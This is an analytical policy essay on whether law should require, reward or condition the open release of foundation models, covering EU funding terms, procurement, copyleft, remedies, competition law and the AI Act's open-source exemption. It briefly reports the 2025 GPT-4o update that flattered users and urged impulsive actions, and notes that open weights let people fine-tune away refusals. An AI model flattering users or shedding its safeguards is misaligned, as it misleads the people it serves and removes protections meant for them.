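# Mandatory and Conditional Openness for Foundation Models, and the Governance of Their Use

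## What is released when a model is opened, and what rules can ask

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which other people can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on such models. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the model itself, so anyone can download it, change it and run it on their own machines.

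Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether the law should require developers to publish their models, reward them for doing so, leave the choice to them, or allow publication only with safeguards. They also disagree about whether publishing a model makes anyone answerable for what it later does, or whether that takes separate rules on how people deploy and use it. Both disputes are harder to follow because people use "open" for very different amounts of disclosure and often use "accountable" without a definite meaning.

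### The parts of a model

The most important part here is the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The developer produces them by running training code on specialised chips. The code goes through a very large body of text or images and adjusts the numbers as it goes. To use the model, a user also needs its architecture (the structure the numbers fit into) and inference code, the program that processes a request with the model. Developers usually add documentation, such as a model card or technical report, on how they built and tested the model.

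*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides the system more finely, into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application layer, and human labour. System prompts are standing instructions that an operator adds to every user's request. Operational controls include content filters, and the records include usage logs. The paper's main claim is that each component has its own range of openness, and different parties often control different components, so one label for the whole model hides most of what a policymaker needs to know. The components also depend on each other. Published weights are not much use to someone who cannot get the chips to run them, and two products with identical weights can behave very differently because their operators have added different software around them.

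Whether the training data is public also matters in practice. With the weights alone, an outsider can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples to specialise it or change its manner. Rebuilding it on a different architecture requires the original data, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma explained in *Open-Access AI* (2024). *Open-Access AI* compares the weights to a cake, from which nobody can confidently work out the ingredients and how it was baked. Withholding the data mostly hampers people who want to trace the source of a fault or build a successor. It does little to stop someone from removing the safeguards, because fine-tuning is enough to do that, at a cost the essay puts at under $200.

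### From hosted access to a fully open model

At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gave Google DeepMind's Flamingo as an example. The next level is hosted access, where the public can send requests to the model through a website or programming interface but never holds a copy, as with OpenAI's GPT-4. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, but the weights stay on the company's servers and the company decides what training material to accept.

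The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, under terms that vary a good deal. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model under a permissive licence that allows commercial use and any modification. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and Meta also prohibits certain uses.

A fully open model comes with its weights, its code, and its training data or a full account of that data, with no limits on use. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" for models released with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway to open source because Nvidia releases a good amount of the data but not all of it.

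Nobel and colleagues looked up what the developers of ten well-known models had published. Four of the ten show the spread:

| Model | Training data | Training code | Inference code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Claude 4 | Private | Private | Private | Private |
| Meta Llama 4 | Private | Private | Public | Public, restricted licence |
| DeepSeek R1 | Private | Private | Public | Public, permissive licence |
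| Nvidia Nemotron-4 340B | Partly open | Public | Public | Public, permissive licence |

The developers of the ten models published no ongoing logs or performance records from actual use, so outsiders could see little of what happened after release, even for the most open models.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer releases look similar. In August 2026 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition of open-source AI kept by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. None included the account of training data that the definition calls for. Fuller release is possible. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. There is a separate dispute over how much a developer must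 publish before a model counts as open source in law, and in the European Union legal duties depend on the answer.

### What changes once the weights are public

A company that hosts a model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company cannot enforce these safeguards once the weights are published. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the filters off. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and people have shared thousands of text models altered in this way. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The developer cannot monitor these uses centrally, and it cannot recall the model, because existing copies still work after the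 original download is deleted.

Much of what people value in open models comes from these same properties. DeepSeek's release of R1 let outside researchers run safety studies on a near-frontier model without asking the company, and a hospital or bank that uses an open model can keep its data on machines it controls.

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how a developer's options after release can differ. One was an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model in ChatGPT, which the company began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and finished rolling out the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version,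 which took about 24 hours and ended the episode about five days after the rollout began.

In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, at over three million a month. If a fault like April's had turned up in the model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies they had already downloaded.

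Nobody has shown that gpt-oss-120b had such a fault, so the comparison is about remedies, not harm. But the GPT-4o update had passed its checks before launch. The automated evaluations generally looked good, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI overrode the few expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI found the problem by monitoring the model after launch. A developer who publishes weights can still learn of a fault from users, but it can't fix or withdraw the copies they have downloaded. Control over the model also let OpenAI push the bad update to its users in two days, whereas someone running a downloaded model gets only the updates they choose.

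Irreversibility matters more when the published models are more capable, and by late 2026 the strongest are close behind the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate for cyber capabilities was four to seven months, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. These figures may understate the gap, since labs can have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese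 labs make most of the capable open-weight models, so a rule that binds only American or European developers does not cover much of the supply.

### Four positions on what the law should do

Proposals differ on whether a developer may keep a model closed, and on whether it may publish one without first meeting some test. That gives four positions:

- **A duty to open without conditions.** The developer must publish the model, or specified parts of it, whatever the model can do.
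- **A duty to open with conditions.** The developer must publish once the model meets stated safeguards or passes stated tests. Until then the duty does not apply.
- **Freedom to open.** The developer decides, and needs nobody's permission to publish or to refrain.
- **Permission to open only on conditions.** The developer may keep the model closed for good, and may publish it only after meeting the conditions.

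The phrase "conditional openness" can be confusing because it covers both the second and the fourth. The same safety test could appear in either, but passing it obliges the developer to publish in one case and only allows it in the other.

Many well-known advocates of openness defend developers' freedom to release models but have never called for requiring them to do so. Stanford HAI's 2023 brief praised open models for spreading power and speeding up innovation. It asked policymakers to consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible, and warned that licensing and liability for downstream harm would fall hardest on open developers. It did not propose making anyone publish. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, praises several open projects because none of them "asked permission." Hedlin calls a ban on open-weight models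 a big mistake and wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to fund American ones that meet performance and safety criteria, though labs could legally decline the offer.

An argument that open models do a lot of good supports letting developers publish, and perhaps paying them to do so. Requiring an unwilling company to publish needs a further argument.

A rule that allows open release only on certain conditions can amount to a ban if developers cannot meet them. Nobel and colleagues argue that California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had this effect. In their reading, open-weight developers could not have met its monitoring and post-release obligations because they cannot police or patch copies they no longer hold. Whether or not they are right about the bill, their argument suggests checking whether a developer could comply with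 any such rule and still publish the weights.

### Accountability, and who would owe it

The second dispute requires a definition of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens was writing about the European Union, where he thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow meaning, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as fines or a ruined reputation. A body other than the forum may impose the consequences, as when a parliament acts on an auditor's findings.

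Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences; some would count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. Bovens included it because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. He also treated transparency as necessary but not sufficient for accountability, since disclosure to the public need not lead to scrutiny by any particular forum.

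Writers on AI have adopted this definition. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as possible actors, and courts, supervisors and auditors as possible forums. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, treats accountability as absent if any element of the definition is missing. This standard is strict, but it makes vague claims easy to test, because someone who says a rule creates accountability should be able to name the actor, the forum and the consequence.

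The actor behind a hosted model is fairly easy to identify, because one company often trains the model, runs it and sells the product. When the weights are published, different organisations can do these jobs. The *developer* trains the model, an *adapter* modifies it, a *host* stores it or runs it for others, and a *deployer* uses it in a product or a decision. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a health technology company that fine-tunes an open model on its own medical data to make a diagnostic tool. Suppose the company rents cloud servers to run the tool and sells it to a hospital, and the original developer may not know about any of these organisations. The company is an adapter and a deployer, the cloud provider is a host, and the hospital is also a deployer.

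OpenAI anticipated this in its gpt-oss model card, writing that other parties would make their own decisions about keeping their systems safe. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several jurisdictions, and that any party along the way can introduce a harmful behaviour. When the diagnostic tool gives bad advice, the cause might be the original training, the fine-tuning, the filters or the way the hospital used it, and a different actor handles each.

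## The case for a duty to open models, and the rules that would impose it

Advocates of a duty to open models have to show that society loses something important when companies decide for themselves whether to publish their models, and that forcing unwilling companies to publish would prevent that loss.

### Which arguments reach an unwilling developer

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, contains most of the usual arguments for openness. More than 200 organisations signed it, nearly all of them companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, Google and OpenAI. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers run models themselves rather than depend on one supplier. They also say that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers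 of chips, cloud services and applications. Defenders against cyberattacks, in their view, need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that outsiders can look for faults in an open model, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

The signatories ask governments for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but they don't ask for a duty to publish. They defend ordinary distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, but call unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models a legitimate concern. A company can agree with all of this and still sell only hosted access to its best models, as Google and OpenAI do.

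Most of the letter's arguments, including those about access and customer control, support only the freedom to open models. For example, a hospital that wants to keep its data on its own machines needs only one good open model. Because open models now lag so little behind closed ones, compelling the leading closed developer to publish would give the hospital about three months of progress. The gain would be larger if the developers who now publish voluntarily stopped, and nothing obliges them to continue.

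The competition argument justifies forcing developers to open their models only if rivals have no workable alternative to a closed model. It also matters who is making the argument. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon sells cloud services, and a free model from any developer can increase demand for both. A lab that depends on selling access to its model has no such second source of income, so a general duty to open models would harm it much more.

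Cyber defence is a poor basis for a duty to open models. Publishing a model helps defenders and gives attackers little if attackers already have a comparable one, but forcing the release of a model that is ahead of anything attackers can get gives it to both sides on the same day. The developer could instead offer vetted defenders access to the hosted model. Vetting tends to favour large organisations, and the volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software may never be approved, but that is a reason to vet more people rather than to force a release.

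The argument from scrutiny is different, because closed models are the ones outsiders cannot examine. But examiners do not need the weights to be public, since a law could oblige developers to admit auditors and qualified researchers. Publication still has the advantage that nobody gets to choose the examiners. Weights alone are not enough to trace a fault to its source, however, so a duty based on scrutiny would also have to cover the training data or a good account of it.

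The argument from power also applies to developers who are unwilling to open their models. The signatories warn that relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers, and a provider that benefits from this is unlikely to give it up voluntarily. Whether publishing weights would reduce its power is disputed, because the same companies would keep their chips, data and customers.

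### Five instruments and their legal status

None of the following measures puts a general duty on private developers to publish their models. The EU's AI Act lightens some duties for open models but lets developers decide whether to publish.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must publish, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on public funding | Winners of a grant or computing award | Whatever the award terms name, normally after training | Exists, award by award |
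| Procurement rule | Public bodies and their suppliers | Software that public money paid for | In the draft EU act, encouragement only |
| Copyleft claim | Developers that trained on copyleft works | Model, code and training inputs, for every user | Licences exist; advocates want to extend them to models |
| Release as a remedy | A developer that trained unlawfully | Whatever the court orders, after judgment | Proposal |
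| Compulsory access | A dominant company | Access for rivals, after a finding of abuse | Exists for other inputs; publishing a model would be new |

### Conditions on public funding

Funding conditions are the least coercive of the five, because a developer that dislikes the terms need not apply. The EU has used them in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters, which the European Commission opened in *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, for a year. The Commission wrote that it expected the contest to deliver open models.

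Other notices are firmer about openness. The Italian supercomputing consortium CINECA, in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), listed open weights and architecture among the requirements for the model. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* included a commitment to open science and broad community access in the eligibility criteria. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the winner is a group led by the Italian company Domyn, whose model will cover all 24 official EU languages and be openly available.

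So open release was a term of this award. The term binds one consortium and covers the weights and architecture. CINECA's list does not mention training data. The notices give no publication date and require no safety test before release beyond compliance with the AI Act.

An earlier EU contest required less. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* describes the Large AI Grand Challenge, which began in November 2023 and drew 94 proposals. Four start-ups shared €1 million and eight million hours of processor time, and a fifth won a smaller allocation. Each had a year to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters, and then had to either release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A winner could therefore meet the terms by publishing a paper, without releasing the model. A licence limited to non-commercial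 use is also not open source under the usual definition, which forbids discrimination between fields of use.

Some publicly funded projects go much further. The EU is paying €20 million of the €38 million cost of OpenEuroLLM, a group of European language models whose developers are to publish their pre-training datasets, training pipelines and evaluation metrics. The Swiss consortium's fully open model shows that public developers can be this open, but it isn't evidence that Swiss law required them to be.

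The European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would not make any of this a general rule. Under Articles 8 and 9, the EU would at least match the computing time that member states contribute to "frontier AI priority projects", as far as its capacity allows. To qualify, a project must be pioneering, support a challenge in the act's first annex, involve at least three member states, and pool their computing resources. None of these criteria in Article 8 concerns publication, so open release would still be required only if a call for proposals included it.

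### "Public money, public code"

The draft act belongs to a package that the European Commission presented on 3 June 2026. The package also includes a policy paper, *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), which adopts the slogan "public money, public code". The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) has promoted this slogan for nine years. It means that if taxpayers pay for software, the public should be able to use, study, share and improve it.

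The European Commission says it is "guided by" the principle. It will prioritise openness in its own systems, but will not exclude other solutions where security, confidentiality or legal constraints require them. It notes that authorities have often written procurement tenders around the products of established vendors, and suggests that an "open source first" principle could reverse the trend. It promises to write guidelines and best practices to address this. A policy paper of this kind places no duty on national governments or private companies.

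The heading of Article 41 of the draft act includes the phrase "open source first". The article requires the EU and its member states to take measures to "encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open-source components when they build their cloud and AI systems, taking into account security, total cost and other objective criteria. A public body that considers the matter and then buys a closed model would not breach this article.

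The firm "shall" in Article 42 applies only to public bodies that are already making their software available under an open-source licence, and it requires them to use a catalogue connected to the EU's central one. Recital 83, in the explanatory text before the articles, confirms that the rule is for bodies that "voluntarily decide" to share. Recital 84 mentions obligations to conduct an open-source assessment and to make software available for reuse, but the chapter on open source contains neither. In EU law, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself.

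The act is firmer about where technology comes from than about whether it is open. Article 32 would require authorities that buy innovative cloud services and AI systems to consider how far a bidder contributes to European industry, for example by using software designed in the EU. Openness isn't among the listed factors, which would have to remain secondary in awarding the contract.

FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* reads the draft more generously, as requiring administrations to make software bought with public funds available for reuse. Articles 41 and 42 contain no such requirement. The FSFE correctly notes that the strategy is non-binding, and wants the principle to become mandatory in public tenders. That could still happen, since either the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, could seek stronger wording. The proposal needs the agreement of both, according to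 the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The rules would apply a year after the act entered into force.

Even a mandatory version might not cover AI models. The strategy defines open source as software under licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which was written for source code and doesn't settle whether model weights count. The strategy also leaves out shared resources other than code. Open Future, a think tank that works on digital commons, criticises this omission in *Beyond Open Source* (2026), arguing that code is only one input to an AI system and that European developers of open models are short of data. Legislators who wanted publicly funded models to be open would have to name the weights and the data in the text.

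EU law already contains one duty of roughly this kind. The regulation on the European digital identity wallet, an app for proving one's identity, requires the app's software components to be open source, with narrow exceptions. Legislators can evidently write such a rule for a particular public product, but publishing the code of an identity app is much less risky than publishing a highly capable model.

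The main objection to a procurement mandate is quality. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has argued against mandating openness where closed models are better. A tax office or hospital that must buy open models will sometimes get a worse tool, and citizens will be worse served. Supporters can reply that buying closed models also has costs, because the supplier can raise its price later, when the buyer cannot leave. Article 41 deals with the objection by letting buyers weigh function, security and cost, which is also why it imposes so little. Now that the gap between open and closed models is about three months, a preference for open models probably does little harm to routine work, but it could seriously harm work that needs the strongest model available.

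A mandate may also address the wrong problem. Open Future found that existing procurement rules were not the main barrier to leaving proprietary platforms. Public bodies lacked political will, clear guidance and ways to share expertise, and a stricter rule would supply none of these.

### Copyleft claims over training material

Copyleft is a way of using copyright to keep software and texts free. The owner lets anyone copy and change the work, provided that they distribute any copies or adapted versions under the same terms. Some advocates argue that a developer who trains an AI model on copyleft works should distribute the model under free terms as well.

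The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the American organisation behind the best-known copyleft licences, has urged Anthropic and other developers that train on huge datasets from the internet to "share complete training inputs with every user", together with the complete model, the training settings and the source code. The FSF, which holds the copyright in a book published under its own free documentation licence, made the demand in connection with *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over books that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had downloaded from pirate libraries. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the statement.

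This is a demand for a fully open model, which includes much more than the weights. The model's users would receive it, and the free licence would let them pass it to anyone. The FSF has not claimed in court that the law already requires this. In another passage, quoted in Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*, it wrote that if it joined such a lawsuit and found its licence violated, it would request "user freedom as compensation". It added that it is small and has to pick its battles. The word "threatens" in Slashdot's headline overstates this somewhat.

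The legal difficulty is that a copyleft licence is a permission with conditions attached, and the conditions bind a developer only if it needs the permission. In *Bartz* the court ruled that training on the books was fair use, which requires no permission under American law. It left for trial whether Anthropic had acquired its copies lawfully, but the parties settled first. If other courts follow the ruling on training, a developer that obtains a copyleft work lawfully can train on it and ignore the conditions. The question of unlawful acquisition also hardly applies to the FSF's book, because its licence lets anyone copy it without payment.

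Even if a court found that training required permission, the FSF would still have to show that the model is an adaptation of its book, one of a vast number of texts the model was trained on. Other owners could then make the same argument under different copyleft licences. Some of these licences have incompatible terms, so the developer could not satisfy them all with one release.

The FSF has been more flexible about data than its demand suggests. *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes its 2024 position that developers may have valid moral reasons to withhold training data, such as personal medical records. The FSF would still call such a system nonfree, but thought using it could be ethically excusable. The post also interprets the FSF as agreeing that training data is not a model's "source code" in the usual sense.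 If so, the analogy with software is weaker, because the FSF's main software licence centres on the duty to hand over source code.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a separate charity for free software, took a more modest approach in 2024. It described an ideal programming assistant that follows the principle of "FOSS in, FOSS out", where FOSS means free and open-source software. The developer would build it only from freely licensed software, publish the weights and code under a free licence, and make all the training data public. The Conservancy offers this as an aspiration for willing developers and makes no legal claim against others.

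### Release as a remedy for unlawful training

A court could in principle order a developer that broke the law in training a model to publish it, whatever licences the training material carried. The FSF has proposed a remedy of this type, which it calls "user freedom as compensation". *Bartz* instead ended with Anthropic agreeing to a $1.5 billion fund. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* reports that thousands of authors have to share the money with publishers, and that lawyers received more than $100 million. It suggests that the case may have been a bigger win for AI companies than for publishing. Supporters of compelled release can point out that Anthropic got to keep what it had built after a single payment.

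American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models rather than release them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Deletion stops the wrongdoer from benefiting from the model, whereas release would end only the wrongdoer's exclusive access and let everyone else benefit too.

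That is a serious problem when the wrong is the use of other people's material. The FSF wants developers to share the complete training inputs. In a case like *Bartz*, those could include pirated books by authors who have nothing to do with the FSF, and publishing them would repeat the infringement on a larger scale. The FSF has the right to give away only its own book. Publishing medical records or private photographs would do worse harm, which money could not undo.

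A court could limit the order to the weights and a list of sources. This is the best reply available, but it gives up much of what the FSF wants, since users still could not rebuild the model. It also doesn't remove the risk, because models can memorise and reproduce passages of their training data, and nobody can recall a published model if this is discovered later.

The remedy is also poorly matched to the injury. The injured authors would receive a model they may not want, and the developer's competitors would benefit greatly from access to it. The penalty would depend on the model's value rather than on how much the developer took or whom it hurt. A judge could deter unlawful training more precisely with damages.

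### Compulsory access under competition law

Competition law can already force a company to share a valuable input with its rivals. In the EU, the classic test comes from the Court of Justice's 1998 judgment in *Bronner*. A dominant company must supply a rival if the input is indispensable, refusal would be likely to eliminate all competition from that rival, and the company has no objective justification for refusing. If the input is protected by intellectual property, *IMS Health* (2004) also requires that the refusal block a new product that consumers want.

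A closed model would probably not meet this test at present, because several companies sell comparable models and anyone can download one that is about three months behind. The court relaxed the indispensability requirement in 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto, for platforms that a dominant company developed for others to use. That ruling might cover an AI company that invites outside developers to build on its model. But the dispute was about letting another company's app work with the platform, and Google did not have to publish the platform itself.

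Even a successful claim would therefore secure much less than an open model. The rival would probably get access on fair terms, perhaps through the same hosted interface that other customers use, and only after an investigation that could last several generations of models.

The EU's Digital Markets Act works faster, because it sets duties in advance for large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". The Act covers cloud computing, and in November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate two cloud providers, though by June 2026 it had designated none. These cases could make it easier to run an open model on the cloud service of one's choice, but they don't concern publishing a model.

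The standard objection to compulsory access is that it weakens the incentive to invest. Developers spend heavily on training in the hope of selling something that others lack, and they have less reason to do so if rivals can get the result cheaply. Competition authorities can reduce this effect by setting a fee for access, and legislators could let a developer sell its model exclusively for a period before it has to publish. But at the current pace, if that period lasted a year, users could already have had open models of similar strength for nine months when the model came out. Publication would still help researchers who wanted to study that particular model and customers who had built products on it, but it would do little for competition.

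No one knows how much a duty to open models would reduce investment. Voluntary releases are weak evidence, because the companies that choose to release their models expect to benefit.

### Publishing a model that turns out to be dangerous

The July letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of the weights they release. They can accept this risk because they defend a freedom to release weights, which lets a developer keep a model closed if it finds something alarming before launch. An unconditional duty would require the developer to release the model anyway.

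The instruments differ in how likely they are to produce this result. A funding condition fixes the obligation before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A court that orders release as a remedy picks the model because of how the developer obtained its data, which is unrelated to how dangerous the model is. Competition law is the most worrying because it applies to a model that rivals cannot do without, which is likely to be the most capable one.

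Microsoft and the other signatories answer, correctly, that closed models can also be breached or misused. But a company that discovers misuse of a hosted model can close the account. Another answer is that releasing a model adds little marginal risk if similar models are already public. This works well for models behind the frontier, but forcing their release also adds little benefit. The argument does not apply to a model ahead of everything published, for which both the benefit and the danger of release are greatest.

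Supporters of a duty can deal with this by adding an exception. The European Commission's version of "public money, public code" makes exceptions for security and confidentiality, and the Commission wants EU-backed open models to have "appropriate safeguards". Such an exception makes the duty conditional, and somebody has to decide before publication whether a model is safe enough to release.

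## Lighter legal duties in exchange for openness

Legislators can encourage openness without requiring it by placing duties on every developer and then excusing those who release their models openly. A company may still keep its models closed, but it then has extra work to do. The European Union included a provision of this kind in its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that it adopted in 2024. The provision, usually called the open-source exemption, lifts fewer duties than its name suggests, and a developer can qualify for it while keeping the training data and training code secret.

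### What an open model escapes

The Act regulates the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model", which usually means the developer of a foundation model. It applies even if the provider gives the model away for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the EU market.

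Four duties apply by default, according to *Article 53* on the European Commission's site. The developer must:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to regulators on request;
- inform companies that want to build the model into their own products about its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting authors who have opted out of data mining;
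- publish a summary of the training content, using an official template.

Article 54 also requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Developers of qualifying open models are exempt from this duty and from the first two on the list.

| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
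| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The European Commission (2025) gives two reasons for the exemption, both from the Act's preamble. The first is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that a model is already transparent if anyone can obtain its weights and read about its architecture and use, so documentation duties add less. This second reason does not extend to training data. *Recital 104* on the European Commission's site acknowledges that an open release may reveal little about the data or how the developer respected copyright, so the duties on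 training data and copyright remain.

The same reasoning counts against part of the exemption. Weights do not show how a developer tested its model or what the tests found, any more than they show the data. A regulator can run its own tests on a public model, but that won't recover test results the developer kept private. Excusing the developer from informing other companies is easier to defend, because it must already publish information on the model's use to qualify for the exemption. The exemption spares the developer from keeping documentation ready, but the developer must still cooperate with regulators, who can ask it for information.

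The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act and delayed other parts of it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change the exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, has relied mainly on technical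 discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these fail.

### Which licences and business models qualify

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. If the licence withholds any of these rights, the developer must meet every duty. The European Commission says a licence does not qualify if it restricts use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, requires separate commercial licences for particular uses, or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get extra permission. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires such permission from large companies, so Meta cannot claim the exemption for that model. The non-commercial licence that the EU accepted from winners of its Large AI Grand Challenge would not qualify either.

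The Commission's guidelines are less clear on whether a licence can include safety restrictions and still qualify for the lighter duties. The Commission first accepts no limits on use beyond requirements to credit the author and pass the model on under similar terms. A few paragraphs later, it allows terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if these terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. The later passage probably prevails because it is more specific. A developer may also verify the identity of people who download the model, as long as the checks don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin.

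The developer must not charge for the model either, and the Act defines charging broadly. Under *Recital 103*, a developer can lose the exemption by selling technical support for the model, or by using personal data for anything except security or compatibility with other products. Read literally, this would exclude many ordinary open-source companies, which give software away and sell support for it. Under the European Commission's more lenient guidelines, selling support disqualifies a developer only if users have to buy it to get or run the model.

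Suppose a start-up posts its weights on Hugging Face under a permissive licence and also sells hosted access to customers who don't want to run the model themselves. It keeps the exemption because nobody has to buy the hosted service. It may also sell a premium version with extra features. If it later removes the download and offers the model only on its own website, it loses the exemption, even if the site is free to use and earns money from advertisements. Transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of business, do not count as charging for the model.

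Finally, the developer must publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on use. The information on use must cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to build it into a product. The Act does not require the developer to publish the training code or data.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

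Models "with systemic risk" get none of this relief. The Act applies the label to models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the model keeps the label if the Commission rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

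Developers of such models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. These duties apply whether the model is open or closed.

According to Recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt the developer of a model with systemic risk. The exemption exists because publishing a model can partly replace describing it, but publishing does not find or reduce dangerous capabilities. If open models were also exempt from the safety duties, a developer could avoid those duties by publishing the weights, after which a dangerous model could not be withdrawn.

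The compute threshold is a rough measure of danger, however, and distillation makes it less accurate. Under the guidelines, a developer that trains a small model on a large model's outputs doesn't have to count the computation used to train the large model. It must count the computation used to generate the outputs, unless they are publicly accessible. The small model can therefore come close to the large one in ability while staying far below $10^{25}$, and its developer keeps the exemption unless the Commission intervenes.

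### Claims of openness that the definition lets through

"Open-washing" means advertising a model as open source while withholding much of what the term normally implies. Companies already did this to help their reputations, and lighter legal duties give them another reason. In 2024, shortly before the AI Act took effect, the language researchers Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse compared more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to licences. They found that many models that developers called open source were open-weight at best, and that developers often withheld information about their data. They warned against judging a model's openness by a single feature, such as its licence.

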